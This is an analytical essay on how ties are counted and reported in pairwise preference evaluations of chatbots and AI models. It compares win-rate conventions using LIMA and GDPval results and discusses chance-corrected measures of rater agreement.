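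A reader should also count how many of the answer options are treated as ties in the analysis, and check whether the evaluators added "both bad" votes, skipped questions or contradictory verdicts. Contradictory verdicts arise when evaluators show an AI judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if it picks a different text each time. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), a study of judges that assess how relevant texts are to a search query, between about 24% and 45% of pairs ended as ties. In around three quarters of the tied pairs, the judge picked a different text each time with more than 95% confidence. Such a tie is evidence that the judge is unreliable, but provides little evidence about whether the two texts are equally good.

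Next, the evaluators should break the tie rate down by rater. Even if every rater has the same 25% chance of declaring a tie and judges 50 pairs, most will have tie rates anywhere from about 13% to 37%. A rater at 70% or 0% is doing something different. *Paired Preference Tests* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2011) describes using identical samples to identify people who avoid the "no preference" option, so that researchers can remove them. Evaluators should set any rule for removing raters before they know the results, since removing raters changes the tie rate and therefore the headline figure.

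The same breakdown by type of prompt shows whether the ties come from questions that any two models would answer the same way. If they do, the evaluators should report the result with and without those prompts.

### For and against forced choice

Some evaluators avoid these problems by removing the tie option. ASTM, an international standards body, allows tests with or without that option in its standard for paired preference tests. In a forced choice, the rater must pick a sample even if the pick is random. If the choice isn't forced, the form should include "no preference", and the analysts must handle the data differently.

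Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue for forced choice in *GenArena*, a system in which AI judges compare generated images. When they gave a judge a tie option, it declared a tie in nearly 40% of the cases where people had seen a clear winner, which they call "laziness bias". Removing the option raised the share of these cases in which the judge picked the right winner from 54.9% to 83.9%. If its other verdicts stayed the same, the judge was right about three times in four when forced to choose between images it had called tied, so it could evidently detect differences in those pairs that it hadn't reported.

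That comparison leaves out the pairs that people had called ties, where a forced choice is bound to disagree with them. Li and colleagues address this by asking the judge twice, once with the images in each order, and recording a tie if the two choices conflict. This keeps many weak preferences, but it also brings back ties caused by the judge's position bias.

Forced choice also makes the headline rate easier to interpret. The threshold for a preference is zero, the parity line is 50%, and nobody can raise the rate by changing "better" to "significantly better". But raters who see no difference have to invent a preference, as the tasters did with identical chips. These invented preferences mostly cancel out in a large study with random ordering, but without it they can favour whichever answer comes first. A result of 50% could also mean either that the answers were nearly indistinguishable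 or that half the raters strongly preferred each one, a difference that would matter to anyone choosing a product.

*A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) describes whether to offer a "no preference" option as still controversial and tests the option by simulation. The simulated raters chose "no preference" whenever the difference was below a threshold, and the analysis split each such vote equally between the two sides. Over 10,000 runs, the option made the results more precise but also made the differences look smaller than they were. The guide advises against offering the option when using its own software, which cannot model ties.

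Whether to offer raters a tie option depends on the claim. Forced choice suits a claim that one model is better than another, because small differences count. A claim that a model is good enough to replace the baseline needs a tie option with a stated meaning and separate options for "both good" and "both bad". To support both claims, an evaluator can let raters declare a tie and then ask which response they would pick if they had to. This adds a few seconds per tie and shows how many of the "equivalent" responses were slightly worse.

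## Choosing how to count ties

Developers usually want one headline number, and there are at least five common ways to calculate it from wins, ties and losses. These methods give very different figures for LIMA's comparison with GPT-4, which ended in 18% wins, 25% ties and 57% losses.

| Convention | Formula | LIMA against GPT-4 | Two equal models | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count ties as wins (tie-inclusive rate) | w + t | 43% | 62.5% | How often did the baseline fail to win? |
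| Count ties as non-wins (strict win rate) | w | 18% | 37.5% | How often did raters prefer the tested model? |
| Drop ties (decisive-only win rate) | w / (w + l) | 24% | 50% | When raters had a preference, how often was it for the tested model? |
| Split ties (half-credit score) | w + t/2 | 30.5% | 50% | How would the model do if each side got half of the ties? |
| Subtract losses (net preference) | w − l | −39 points | 0 | By how much do wins exceed losses? |

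The fourth column shows what two equally good models would score if raters declared 25% ties.

Whichever model is better, the tie-inclusive rate is never lower than the other three percentages, and the strict win rate is never higher. The tie-inclusive rate exceeds the decisive-only rate by t × l / (1 − t), which is 19 points here. A developer who wants the most flattering figure can therefore choose the tie-inclusive rate before seeing any results.

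The critic's forced-choice estimate in *MetaAI*, 29%, is a sixth figure. It is slightly below the half-credit score because the threshold model assigns more than half of the ties to the better chatbot.

### Ties as wins, or as non-wins

The tie-inclusive rate suits decisions in which an equally good answer is good enough. For example, a firm that could get its reports much more cheaply from a model mainly wants to know how often they would be worse than its current ones. The rate misleads the many readers who take it for a win rate or compare it with 50%.

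The strict win rate suits the opposite decision, such as whether to pay more for a new model, where a tie is no reason to switch. In effect, it counts every tie as a win for the baseline, which is why LIMA's strict win rate of 18% against GPT-4 and GPT-4's tie-inclusive rate of 82% add up to 100%. The strict rate can make a close contest look one-sided. LIMA's strict win rate against Bard was 33%, and a reader might suppose that Bard won the other 67%, but Bard won 42% and the rest were ties.

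Two months after LIMA, Meta's *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar comparison more clearly. It reported that its largest chat model won 36% of comparisons against ChatGPT and tied 31.5%, so readers can work out that the model lost 32.5% and had a narrow lead. In LIMA's wording, the model would have been "equivalent or preferred" in 67.5% of cases.

### Dropping ties or splitting them

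Dropping ties is common in chatbot research. *LIMIT* drops them on LIMA's test prompts, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) leaves them out of its human comparisons with GPT-4 and Claude. *Llama 2* reports ties for its human raters but drops them from a chart of GPT-4's verdicts.

In chess, each player gets half a point for a draw. Patwardhan and colleagues score ties the same way when they measure agreement between GDPval's graders, using 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The average of these values is the half-credit score, but the paper's headline chart gives ties full credit.

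Both conventions put equality at 50%, and they always agree on which side is ahead. They differ on the size of the lead. With ties split it is (w − l)/2, and with ties dropped it is

w / (w + l) − 1/2 = (w − l) / (2(1 − t)).

Dropping ties multiplies the gap between two models' win rates by 1/(1 − t), where t is the fraction of comparisons that are ties. With 25% ties, LIMA's deficit against GPT-4 grows by a third, from 19.5 points to 26.

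Dropping ties and splitting them produce very different scores when nearly every comparison is a tie, as with the safety ratings in *PRIMEAPE*. A model that wins 1% of comparisons, loses 3% and ties 96% scores 25% if the evaluators drop the ties and 49% if they split them. The same model can therefore sound dangerous or as safe as its rival, depending on the method. A buyer would learn more from the 3% loss rate and from reading the comparisons the model lost.

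The choice can also change a ranking. For example, two models might be tested against the same baseline. Model A wins 10%, ties 88% and loses 2%, while model B wins 60%, ties 10% and loses 30%. Dropping ties gives A the higher win rate, 83% to 67%, but counting each tie as half a win puts B ahead, 65% to 54%.

#### The same dispute in clinical trials

Medical statisticians have debated this choice. Heart trials often track several outcomes of unequal importance, such as death and hospital admission. In *The win ratio*, Pocock, Ariti and colleagues (2012) proposed comparing treated patients with untreated ones in pairs. If one patient died first, the other wins. If there is no winner on deaths, the pair is compared on hospital admissions, and if there is still no winner, it is a tie. The win ratio is w/l, so it excludes ties.

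Brunner, Vandemeulebroecke and Mütze (2021), in *Win odds*, give half of each tie to each side instead:

win odds = (w + t/2) / (l + t/2)

If treated patients win 4% of pairs, lose 2% and tie in 94%, the win ratio is 2 and the win odds are 51/49, or about 1.04. The drug looks powerful by the win ratio and nearly useless by the win odds.

The case for dropping ties is that they don't show which treatment is better. A short trial has many ties because few patients have had time to fall ill, and splitting those ties would make a good drug look weak. The case for splitting them is that a patient can't know in advance whether treatment will make a difference. A win ratio of 2 could also come from 60% wins and 30% losses, a far larger benefit per patient.

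Which argument is stronger depends on why the ties occurred. If the trial ended too soon to separate two patients, their tie is closer to missing data than to a finding of equality. But if both patients were followed for years and did equally well, the tie is part of the result.

In chatbot comparisons, dropping ties is easier to defend when raters chose "neither" because they couldn't judge the answers, or when the test included many trivial prompts. If the prompts are a fair sample of what users ask, and raters really found the answers equal, dropping ties hides how often users would see no difference. Against GPT-4, LIMA has a win ratio of 0.32, which ignores ties, and win odds of 0.44, which count each tie as half a win for each model.

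#### Net preference

Net preference, which trial statisticians call the net benefit, carries the same information as the half-credit score, but its sign shows which chatbot is ahead. *AlpaGasus* (2023), a study that trained a chatbot on a small filtered dataset, adds 1 to the net preference and calls the result a winning score, so a score of 1 means equal wins and losses. LIMA's winning score against GPT-4 would be 0.61.

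A net preference can sound larger than it is because every comparison that switches from a loss to a win counts twice. It also hides the amount of disagreement. The Llama 2 model's net preference of +3.5 points came from 36% wins and 32.5% losses, but 3.5% wins and no losses would give the same figure.

### Statistical models with a tie parameter

The simple formulas work for one pair of chatbots. Leaderboards compare dozens, and some pairs meet more often than others, so their builders usually fit a single statistical model to all the verdicts. The standard starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot i a positive strength pᵢ and sets the chance that i beats j at pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). It doesn't allow for ties, so statisticians have extended it in two main ways.

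Rao and Kupper (1967), in *Ties in Paired-Comparison Experiments*, added a threshold. A competitor wins only if its advantage is large enough for the judge to notice:

P(i wins) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + θpⱼ)

Ties never occur when θ = 1 and become more common as θ rises. This is the threshold model from the discussion of what ties mean, with a slightly different curve in place of the bell curve.

Davidson (1970), in *On Extending the Bradley-Terry Model to Accommodate Ties in Paired Comparison Experiments*, gave ties a term of their own:

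P(i wins) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ + ν√(pᵢpⱼ))

P(tie) = ν√(pᵢpⱼ) / (pᵢ + pⱼ + ν√(pᵢpⱼ))

The parameter ν (nu) measures how readily judges declare ties. When ν = 0, they never do. Two equally strong competitors tie with probability ν / (2 + ν), and ties become rarer as the gap in strength grows.

For a single pair, the strengths and ν follow directly from the three shares:

pᵢ / pⱼ = w / l and ν = t / √(wl)

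For LIMA against GPT-4, the strength ratio is 18/57, or 0.32, and ν is 0.78. If ν were zero and the strengths stayed the same, LIMA would win 24% of comparisons, its decisive-only rate. Rao and Kupper's model, fitted to the same three shares, gives 29%, which is consistent with the critic's estimate.

Both models fit the LIMA result perfectly, because each has two adjustable numbers and the result has only two independent shares. We therefore can't tell whether 24% or 29% is the better guess about a forced choice without asking raters to make one.

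Ratings raise the same problem for readers. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* ranks models on GDPval tasks by Elo, a rating system from chess. In standard Elo, a lead of d points gives an expected half-credit score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Claude Opus 5.5 leads the table at 1866, against 1600 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which the company uses as its fixed reference. On the usual scale, that gap gives Opus an expected score of about 82%. Opus leads the second-placed model, Muse Wonder Full, by only 9 points, or about 51% to 49%. Without the share of ties, the ratings don't show whether those two models usually tie or each win about half the time.

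### GDPval's three published counts

GDPval is a good test of these conventions because OpenAI has published one set of results in three ways. Professionals averaging 14 years of experience wrote the tasks from their own work and supplied a finished deliverable for each, such as a report or a spreadsheet. The results cover the 220 public tasks. In Patwardhan and colleagues' original study, each model attempted every task three times and three graders judged each attempt, for 1,980 comparisons per model.

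The graders saw the request and any reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because work by Grok, xAI's model, sometimes included its name. OpenAI describes a tie as meaning that the model's work was "as good as" the professional's. That is a stronger claim than "neither is significantly better", the wording used in the LIMA study.

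An appendix to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 announcement lists two rows of results with "ties allowed", one for "wins or ties" and one for "clear wins", and a third row headed "no ties". The table lists these alongside the other conventions.

| Measure | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Pro | Rise, GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins or ties (published) | 38.8% | 70.9% | 74.1% | 32.1 |
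| Clear wins (published) | 35.5% | 49.8% | 60.0% | 14.3 |
| "No ties" (published) | 37.1% | 61.0% | 67.6% | 23.9 |
| Ties dropped | 36.7% | 63.1% | 69.8% | 26.4 |
| Ties split | 37.2% | 60.4% | 67.1% | 23.2 |
| Threshold-model estimate | 37.1% | 60.7% | 67.4% | 23.6 |
| Net preference | −25.7 | +20.7 | +34.1 | 46.4 |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Thinking, the headline rate rose by 32 points, or 83% in relative terms, while the rate of clear wins rose by 14 points, or 40%.

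OpenAI wrote that the model "beats or ties" professionals in 70.9% of comparisons. The model won only 49.8% outright, but others soon repeated the combined figure without mentioning ties. Aman Arora (2025), in a blog post on rebuilding the benchmark, wrote that the model "outperforms these industry professionals 70.9% of the time". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick saying that it "wins 71% of the time". Stating clearly that a rate includes ties evidently doesn't stop people from repeating it as a win rate.

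#### How OpenAI may have made the "no ties" row

OpenAI doesn't explain this row. Splitting the ties comes within about 0.6 points of the reported figures for both GPT-5.2 models, though rounding can explain only about 0.1 points of that gap. Dropping the ties is the obvious reading, but it fits much worse. It would give 63.1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 69.8% for Pro, each more than two points above the reported figure.

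The threshold model fits better. It estimates what graders would have done if forced to choose, and all three of its estimates are within 0.3 points of the published row. OpenAI's labels also suggest a forced choice, since "ties allowed" implies that ties were not allowed in the remaining row. Graders might have answered a follow-up question after declaring a tie, or OpenAI might have broken ties using their rankings.

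Other methods could produce similar figures. If OpenAI settled each tie at random and had about 1,980 comparisons per model, chance could easily move the result by half a point. Dropping ties within each task and then averaging across tasks would also give a different result from dropping them all at once. A forced choice is the most likely explanation, but readers have to guess because OpenAI didn't say how it counted ties.

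#### Where the added ties came from

More than half of the increase in the headline rate came from ties, which rose from 3.3% to 21.1% of comparisons. Graders may have recorded more ties because the model's work came closer in quality to the professionals'.

Davidson's model suggests that the average gap in quality wasn't the only thing that changed. The tie parameter ν is 0.07 for GPT-5 and 0.55 for GPT-5.2 Thinking. If graders had remained as reluctant to declare ties as they were with GPT-5, even a model exactly as good as the professionals would have tied only 3.4% of the time.

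A change in the grading may be the cause. Different instructions, a new form, new graders or a different number of deliverables to rank at once could each raise the tie rate. GPT-5's 38.8% is almost identical to a figure of 39.0% in the original paper, so OpenAI may have reused old verdicts for GPT-5 and collected new ones for GPT-5.2. The announcement doesn't mention any change in procedure.

Changes in the work itself may also have produced ties. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. Before they improved its instructions, more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. A flaw like that gives a grader an easy reason to prefer the professional's version. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 Thinking had tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 lacked. If these helped it avoid visible flaws, graders may often have compared two clean documents that both completed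 the task.

The other figures don't fully fit this second explanation. GPT-5 won more than a third of its comparisons, so much of its work must have been presentable, yet it hardly ever tied. GPT-5.2 Pro should have produced documents at least as clean as GPT-5.2 Thinking's, but it tied only 14.1% of the time. Its larger lead explains little of the gap in tie rates, since with the same ν as GPT-5.2 Thinking it would have tied about 20% of the time. A change in grading therefore seems at least as likely, though both could have contributed.

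Graders' readiness to declare ties can change the headline rate even when the quality of the work stays the same. Under Davidson's model, if graders had been as ready to declare ties for GPT-5 as they were for GPT-5.2 Thinking, GPT-5 would have had 29.0% wins, 21.1% ties and 49.9% losses. Its tie-inclusive rate would have been 50.1% instead of 38.8%, and the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Thinking would have been 20.8 points instead of 32.1. GPT-5's half-credit score would have moved by only about two points.

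OpenAI could settle the question by mixing some of GPT-5's old deliverables into a new round of grading. If those deliverables tie much more often than before, the graders' habits or instructions have changed. Any developer who tracks a tie-inclusive rate over several years should do this regularly.

#### A calculation in which ties should count

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimate how much time a professional would save by trying a model first and redoing the task if the result is unsatisfactory. If H is the time the professional needs, M the model's time, R the time to review its work and s the chance that the work is good enough, then the expected time is

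M + R + (1 − s) × H.

On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. The paper defines s as the share of deliverables that graders rated better than the professional's, which would exclude ties. But its value for GPT-5 is 39.0%, close to the 38.8% that OpenAI later gave for wins or ties and well above the 35.5% for clear wins. The paper probably counts ties in s and words the definition loosely.

Counting ties makes sense because nobody would redo work that was as good as their own. At a rate of 39.0%, trying GPT-5 once makes the professional 1.12 times as fast. At 35.5%, it would be about 1.08 times. If the professional keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, the speedup is 1.39 times at 39.0% and would be about 1.26 times at 35.5%.

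Even the tie-inclusive rate may be too strict for this purpose, because it counts as losses some work that many clients would have used. When other experts reviewed the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's.

### What happened to the three counts

Later announcements have been less informative. OpenAI's page for GPT-5.4 reports 83.0%, labeled "wins or ties" in the main table, and gives no separate figure for clear wins. The detailed table further down repeats the 83.0%, labeled only "GDPval".

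Readers can still calculate that losses fell from 29.1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking to 17.0% for GPT-5.4, but they can't tell how much of the gain came from wins. If the tie rate stayed at 21.1%, wins rose from 49.8% to 61.9%. If wins didn't rise, ties reached 33.2%. OpenAI also ran GPT-5.4 at a slightly higher reasoning setting than GPT-5.2, so the new model accounts for only part of the difference.

The same page reports that people preferred GPT-5.4's presentations to GPT-5.2's "68.0% of the time", without mentioning ties. If raters had no tie option, GPT-5.4 lost 32% of these comparisons. If a fifth were ties and 68% is the share of all comparisons it won, it lost 12%. If OpenAI excluded those ties before calculating the 68%, it won 54.4% of all comparisons and lost 25.6%.

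OpenAI also labels GPT-5.5's 84.9% "wins or ties", and it is 1.9 points above GPT-5.4's rate. If the tie rate rose by more than 1.9 points between the two rounds of grading, GPT-5.5 won a smaller share of its comparisons than GPT-5.4 did.

As of November 2026, published coverage of GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal successor to GDPval, gave only differences between models' scores. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, on longer projects in consulting, finance and design, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points above its predecessor and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 5.3 points above GPT-6.1 Sol. It does not report the scores themselves or how ties were counted.

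The meaning of a 6.2-point gain depends on how the score counts ties and which outcomes changed. If the score counts ties as wins and the whole gain came from losses that became ties, the half-credit score rose by 3.1 points and the win rate didn't change. If the score counts only wins and the whole gain came from ties that became wins, the half-credit score also rose by 3.1 points, but the tie-inclusive rate didn't change. If the whole gain came from losses that became wins, the win rate, tie-inclusive rate and half-credit score all rose by 6.2 points.

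Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, takes its figures from the public GDPval leaderboard. It charts the win rate by default and offers wins plus ties as a menu option. Someone who compares Epoch's default chart with OpenAI's headline figures could easily conclude that one of them is wrong.

A later version of the paper by Patwardhan and colleagues describes OpenAI's public automated grader as picking the better of two deliverables. If the grader rarely declares a tie, its results shouldn't be reported beside the human graders' "wins or ties", because parity corresponds to a different value in each rate. The same version also corrects the share of tasks in which the best model matched or beat experts from just over half to just under half.

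Differences in how ties are counted might explain some disagreements between leaderboards. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.2's official score was more than 10 points above that of Claude Opus 4.5, but Artificial Analysis placed it only slightly ahead. Opus 4.5 would have scored about 60% with ties counted as wins. If its tie rate was as low as GPT-5's, its half-credit score was about 58%, only two points below GPT-5.2 Thinking's. The two organisations ran separate assessments, so the discrepancy may have other causes. Without the tie rate for Opus 4.5, nobody outside OpenAI can check whether tie counting contributed to it.

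### A rule for reporting

Evaluators should publish the shares of wins, ties and losses, state how ties are counted in any single figure, and choose that method before grading starts.

Choosing how to count ties in advance stops developers from trying several conventions and keeping the one with the best result. The plan should also cover smaller choices that change the tie rate, such as how to treat "both are bad" votes and split decisions, and whether to average over comparisons or over tasks. A plan is not enough by itself, because a developer can commit in advance to the tie-inclusive rate and still be sure of reporting the largest number. Publishing the shares of wins, ties and losses solves that problem, since readers can then calculate whichever measure they need.

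If there is room for only one figure, the half-credit score is a sensible default for a claim about which side is better. A score of 50% always indicates equality, and the score changes relatively little when raters become more or less willing to declare ties. For a claim that a model could replace the baseline, the share of losses contains the same information as the tie-inclusive rate but is clearer, because few readers would mistake "worse than the professional's in 29.1% of comparisons" for a win rate.

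The full result fits in one sentence. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, it would be "Graders preferred the model's work in 49.8% of comparisons and the professional's in 29.1%, and rated them equally good in 21.1%." For LIMA, it would be "Raters preferred LIMA's answer in 18% of comparisons and GPT-4's in 57%, and found neither significantly better in 25%."

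## Checking and reporting how far raters agree

A preference rate means little if it depends on who did the rating. To check this, evaluators can give the same pairs of answers to two or more raters and measure how often their verdicts match. The tie option complicates this because a rater who picks LIMA's answer and one who picks "neither" disagree less than two raters who pick opposite answers.

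### Tie-discounted agreement

Zhou and colleagues give a pair of raters one point if they choose the same label, half a point if exactly one of them chooses a tie, and nothing if they pick opposite answers. The average score is the tie-discounted agreement. They measured it on 50 shared examples, each with a randomly chosen prompt and two randomly chosen answers. The last column corrects for chance, as explained below.

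| Who rated the examples | Tie-discounted agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two crowd workers | 82% | 0.62 |
| A crowd worker and an author | 81% | 0.60 |
| Two authors | 78% | 0.53 |
| A crowd worker and GPT-4 | 78% | 0.53 |
| An author and GPT-4 | 79% | 0.55 |

OpenAI uses the same measure for GDPval in different notation. Patwardhan and colleagues score each verdict H as 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie or 0 for a loss, and define the agreement between two graders as the average of 1 − |H₁ − H₂|. Identical verdicts therefore earn a full point, a tie paired with a win or a loss earns half a point, and a win paired with a loss earns nothing. Agreement averaged 70.8% between human experts and 65.7% between the experts and OpenAI's automated grader.

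LIMA's crowd workers agreed with each other more than GDPval's professionals did, but that doesn't mean they were better raters. Meta's team had screened them for agreement, and GDPval's graders had to compare long professional documents.

An agreement of 82% means that two workers gave the same label in somewhere between 64% and 82% of cases. The share is 64% if every disagreement involved one tie, and 82% if all the disagreements were between opposite answers. The paper doesn't give the number of disagreements of each kind.

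### How much agreement chance would produce

Raters can score quite well on this measure without reading anything. Suppose two raters ignore the answers and declare wins, ties and losses at random, in shares w, t and l. They pick opposite answers with probability 2wl, which costs a full point. Exactly one of them declares a tie with probability 2t(1 − t), which costs half a point. Their expected agreement is therefore

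1 − 2wl − t(1 − t).

Zhou and colleagues don't publish the labels for their 50 examples, so this calculation needs a stand-in. LIMA's results pooled over the five baselines are 34.4% wins, 22.8% ties and 42.8% losses, which gives a chance level of about 53%. The usual correction measures how much of the distance from chance to perfect agreement the raters covered:

(observed − chance) / (1 − chance).

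For the crowd workers, this is (0.82 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or about 0.62.

A rater who always answers "tie" does better than the random guessers. That rater earns a full point whenever the other rater also declares a tie and half a point otherwise, for an average of

t + (1 − t)/2 = (1 + t)/2,

which is about 61% here. (The parity line has the same formula.) An evaluator who sees 61% agreement between two raters can't rule out that one of them never looked at the answers.

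For GDPval, the chance level is again about 53%, based on the shares of wins, ties and losses that OpenAI published for GPT-5. Correcting for chance turns the experts' 70.8% agreement into 0.37 and the automated grader's 65.7% into 0.26. Both corrected figures are probably too high, because the agreement rates average over several models, some much weaker than GPT-5, and the chance level rises as results become more one-sided.

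Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI also report that agreement is highest for the least capable models. Their explanation is that graders can more easily tell those models' work from a professional's. That is plausible, but chance would produce the same pattern. If a model wins 10% of comparisons, ties 5% and loses 85%, two graders assigning those labels at random at those rates will average 78% agreement.

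### Weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Tie-discounted agreement corrected for chance is linearly weighted kappa, a standard statistic. Cohen's kappa, from 1960, applies the same correction but counts only exact matches. Weighted kappa, from 1968, also gives partial credit for near misses. With linear weights on a scale of loss, tie and win, labels one step apart get half credit, as they do in tie-discounted agreement.

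Cohen calculated the chance level from each rater's own label shares, while the calculation above uses the same shares for both raters. The results are close when raters use the labels in similar proportions. For the rater who always answers "tie", Cohen's method correctly gives a weighted kappa of exactly zero.

Patwardhan and colleagues report only uncorrected agreement. They write that Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa (for several raters) and Krippendorff's alpha are "less directly applicable" because GDPval's scores are ordinal (the labels have a natural order). They are right about the basic form of kappa, which counts a disagreement between a win and a tie as heavily as one between a win and a loss. But statisticians developed weighted kappa and the ordinal version of Krippendorff's alpha for ordinal data. In *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient*, Gwet writes alpha in the same form as weighted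 kappa and lists weights for several kinds of scale. Alpha also handles any number of raters and allows for missing ratings, so it would suit GDPval well.

The choice of weights affects the result. For three ordered labels, Gwet's ordinal weights give a tie two-thirds credit against a win or a loss, and quadratic weights give it three-quarters. With quadratic weights, a rater who always answers "tie" would have an uncorrected agreement of 81% on LIMA's pooled results. Evaluators should therefore name the weights along with the coefficient. Half credit is a sensible default because it matches the half-credit score.

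### When one label dominates

Kappa has a well-known weakness when raters use one label for nearly everything. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, gives an example in which two raters look for a trait in 125 people. Both find it in 118 people, they disagree about the other seven, and they never agree that anyone lacks it. They agree in 94.4% of cases, but the chance level is 94.6%, so the corrected figure is about −0.03. (The calculation uses Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa.)

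Gwet argues that this chance level is far too high because it treats every rating as if it might be a guess. His alternative, AC1, assumes that raters guess only some of the time, that they spread their guesses evenly over the labels, and that very uneven labels are a sign of little guessing. For two labels, if p is the average share of one of them, the chance level is

2p(1 − p).

This is 5.4% in the example, and AC1 is 0.94. A weighted version, AC2, covers ordered labels. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) also argues for AC1 over kappa, using three evaluators' assessments of 57 clinical trials.

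For LIMA, the choice between AC2 and a kappa-type statistic hardly matters, because the workers used all three labels often. With half credit for ties and the pooled results, AC2 is 0.61 and the kappa-type figure is 0.62. The two diverge on questions such as safety, where raters may declare ties in 96% of comparisons. Suppose two raters tick "tie" 96% of the time, "win" 1% and "loss" 3%, all without reading the responses. With half credit, their agreement will be about 96%, their weighted kappa about zero, and their AC2 0.96.

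In this case kappa is right and AC2 is badly wrong, because habitual ticking breaks AC2's assumption that people guess evenly. If the raters had read everything carefully and nearly all the answers really were equally safe, kappa would be the misleading one. An evaluator can find out which happened by including control pairs with an obvious winner, but not from the coefficients alone.

The common verbal labels for kappa don't help much either. On the scale Landis and Koch published in 1977, LIMA's 0.62 is "substantial" and GDPval's 0.37 is "fair", but the cut-offs are arbitrary. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying that scale to AC1, because AC1 values aren't comparable with kappa values.

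### What happens when evaluators leave out ties

Reported agreement rises sharply if evaluators discard every comparison that either rater called a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports agreement with and without these comparisons. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers to them.

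On the opening questions, people agreed with each other 63% of the time with ties included and 81% without them. On the follow-ups, the figures were 67% and 82%. The paper also gives the number of votes behind each percentage (721 with ties and 479 without on the opening questions), so readers can roughly reconstruct how people voted.

| Verdicts of the two raters | Number | Exact agreement | Tie-discounted agreement | Ties left out |
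|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 388 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both a tie | 66 | 1 | 1 | excluded |
| One tie, one winner | 176 | 0 | 0.5 | excluded |
| Opposite winners | 91 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Result** | **721** | **63%** | **75%** | **81%** |

The middle result, 75%, is the one to compare with LIMA's 82% and GDPval's 70.8%. Corrected for chance, it is at most 0.48.

Some of the increase from 63% to 81% is automatic, since random guessing among three labels gives 33% exact agreement and guessing between two gives 50%. The rest comes from removing the verdicts on which people agreed least. When one rater declared a tie, the other did so only 43% of the time. Ties were 21% of all verdicts, so this is about twice the rate expected by chance, and the label wasn't meaningless. But in most cases the second rater preferred one of the "equivalent" answers. An agreement figure that excludes ties therefore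 doesn't measure agreement on the least reliable part of an "equivalent or preferred" rate.

Zheng and colleagues explain both versions clearly in the body of the paper, but in the abstract they report only the version without ties, "over 80% agreement" between GPT-4 and people. With ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time.

Leaving out ties can also make a poor judge look nearly as good as a strong one. In votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with people 87% of the time without ties, and an early version of Claude agreed 84% of the time. With ties included, and a judge's contradictory verdicts counted as ties, the figures were 64% and 53%. Leaving out comparisons where either side had a tie removed more than half of Claude's comparisons with people and 37% of GPT-4's.

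Some judges have the opposite problem and rarely declare a tie. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 declared ties on only 4.25% of single-turn questions. The study also tested a method that scores answers by the individual facts they contain. GPT-4.1 picked the same winner as people 2,298 times, against 1,862 for the fact-based method, but it also picked the opposite winner more often, 1,102 times against 817. With ties left out, the fact-based method agreed with people slightly more often, 70% of the time against 68%. Readers can only see this trade-off if researchers publish the full table of labels.

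### Human agreement is not a ceiling

Researchers often treat agreement between people as the best an automated judge could achieve. Patwardhan and colleagues say their grader is only 5% below the human level. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), a study of AI-written research reports, calls the 71.4% agreement between its experts "a practical upper bound" for models trained on their verdicts.

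A simple model shows why this is wrong. Suppose there are no ties and each person picks the better answer with probability p, making mistakes independently of everyone else. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is

p² + (1 − p)².

If this equals 71.4%, p is about 0.83. A perfect judge would then agree with an individual expert about 83% of the time, well above the supposed upper bound. Even if there is no right answer and people differ only in taste, a judge who always predicts the majority's choice will match individuals at least as often as they match each other.

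This also explains how GPT-4 could agree with people more often (85%) than they agreed with each other (81%) on MT-Bench when Zheng and colleagues left out ties. Under the same model, a perfect judge would have agreed with people 89% of the time. For GDPval, where GPT-5's results included few ties, a perfect grader would have reached about 82%, so OpenAI's automated grader fell short by about 16 points rather than five. These are rough estimates, since real raters find some pairs much harder than others.

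### Disagreement about strong models

Raters agree more when one answer is clearly better. On MT-Bench, agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs, again excluding ties. *ReFigBench* (2026), which tests whether AI models can rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, found a similar pattern. Its automated judge agreed with people's preferences 46.7% of the time when its scores for the two versions differed by less than two points, and 87.0% when they differed by more than ten. Agreement measured on a mix of strong and weak models may therefore be far higher than agreement on two strong ones.

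In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology compared 60 pairs of short stories. In 40 pairs, the stories came from GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o, and in the other 20, they came from DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. The students had to choose a winner, so two people choosing at random would agree half the time. On overall preference, the students agreed only 51.9% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.038.

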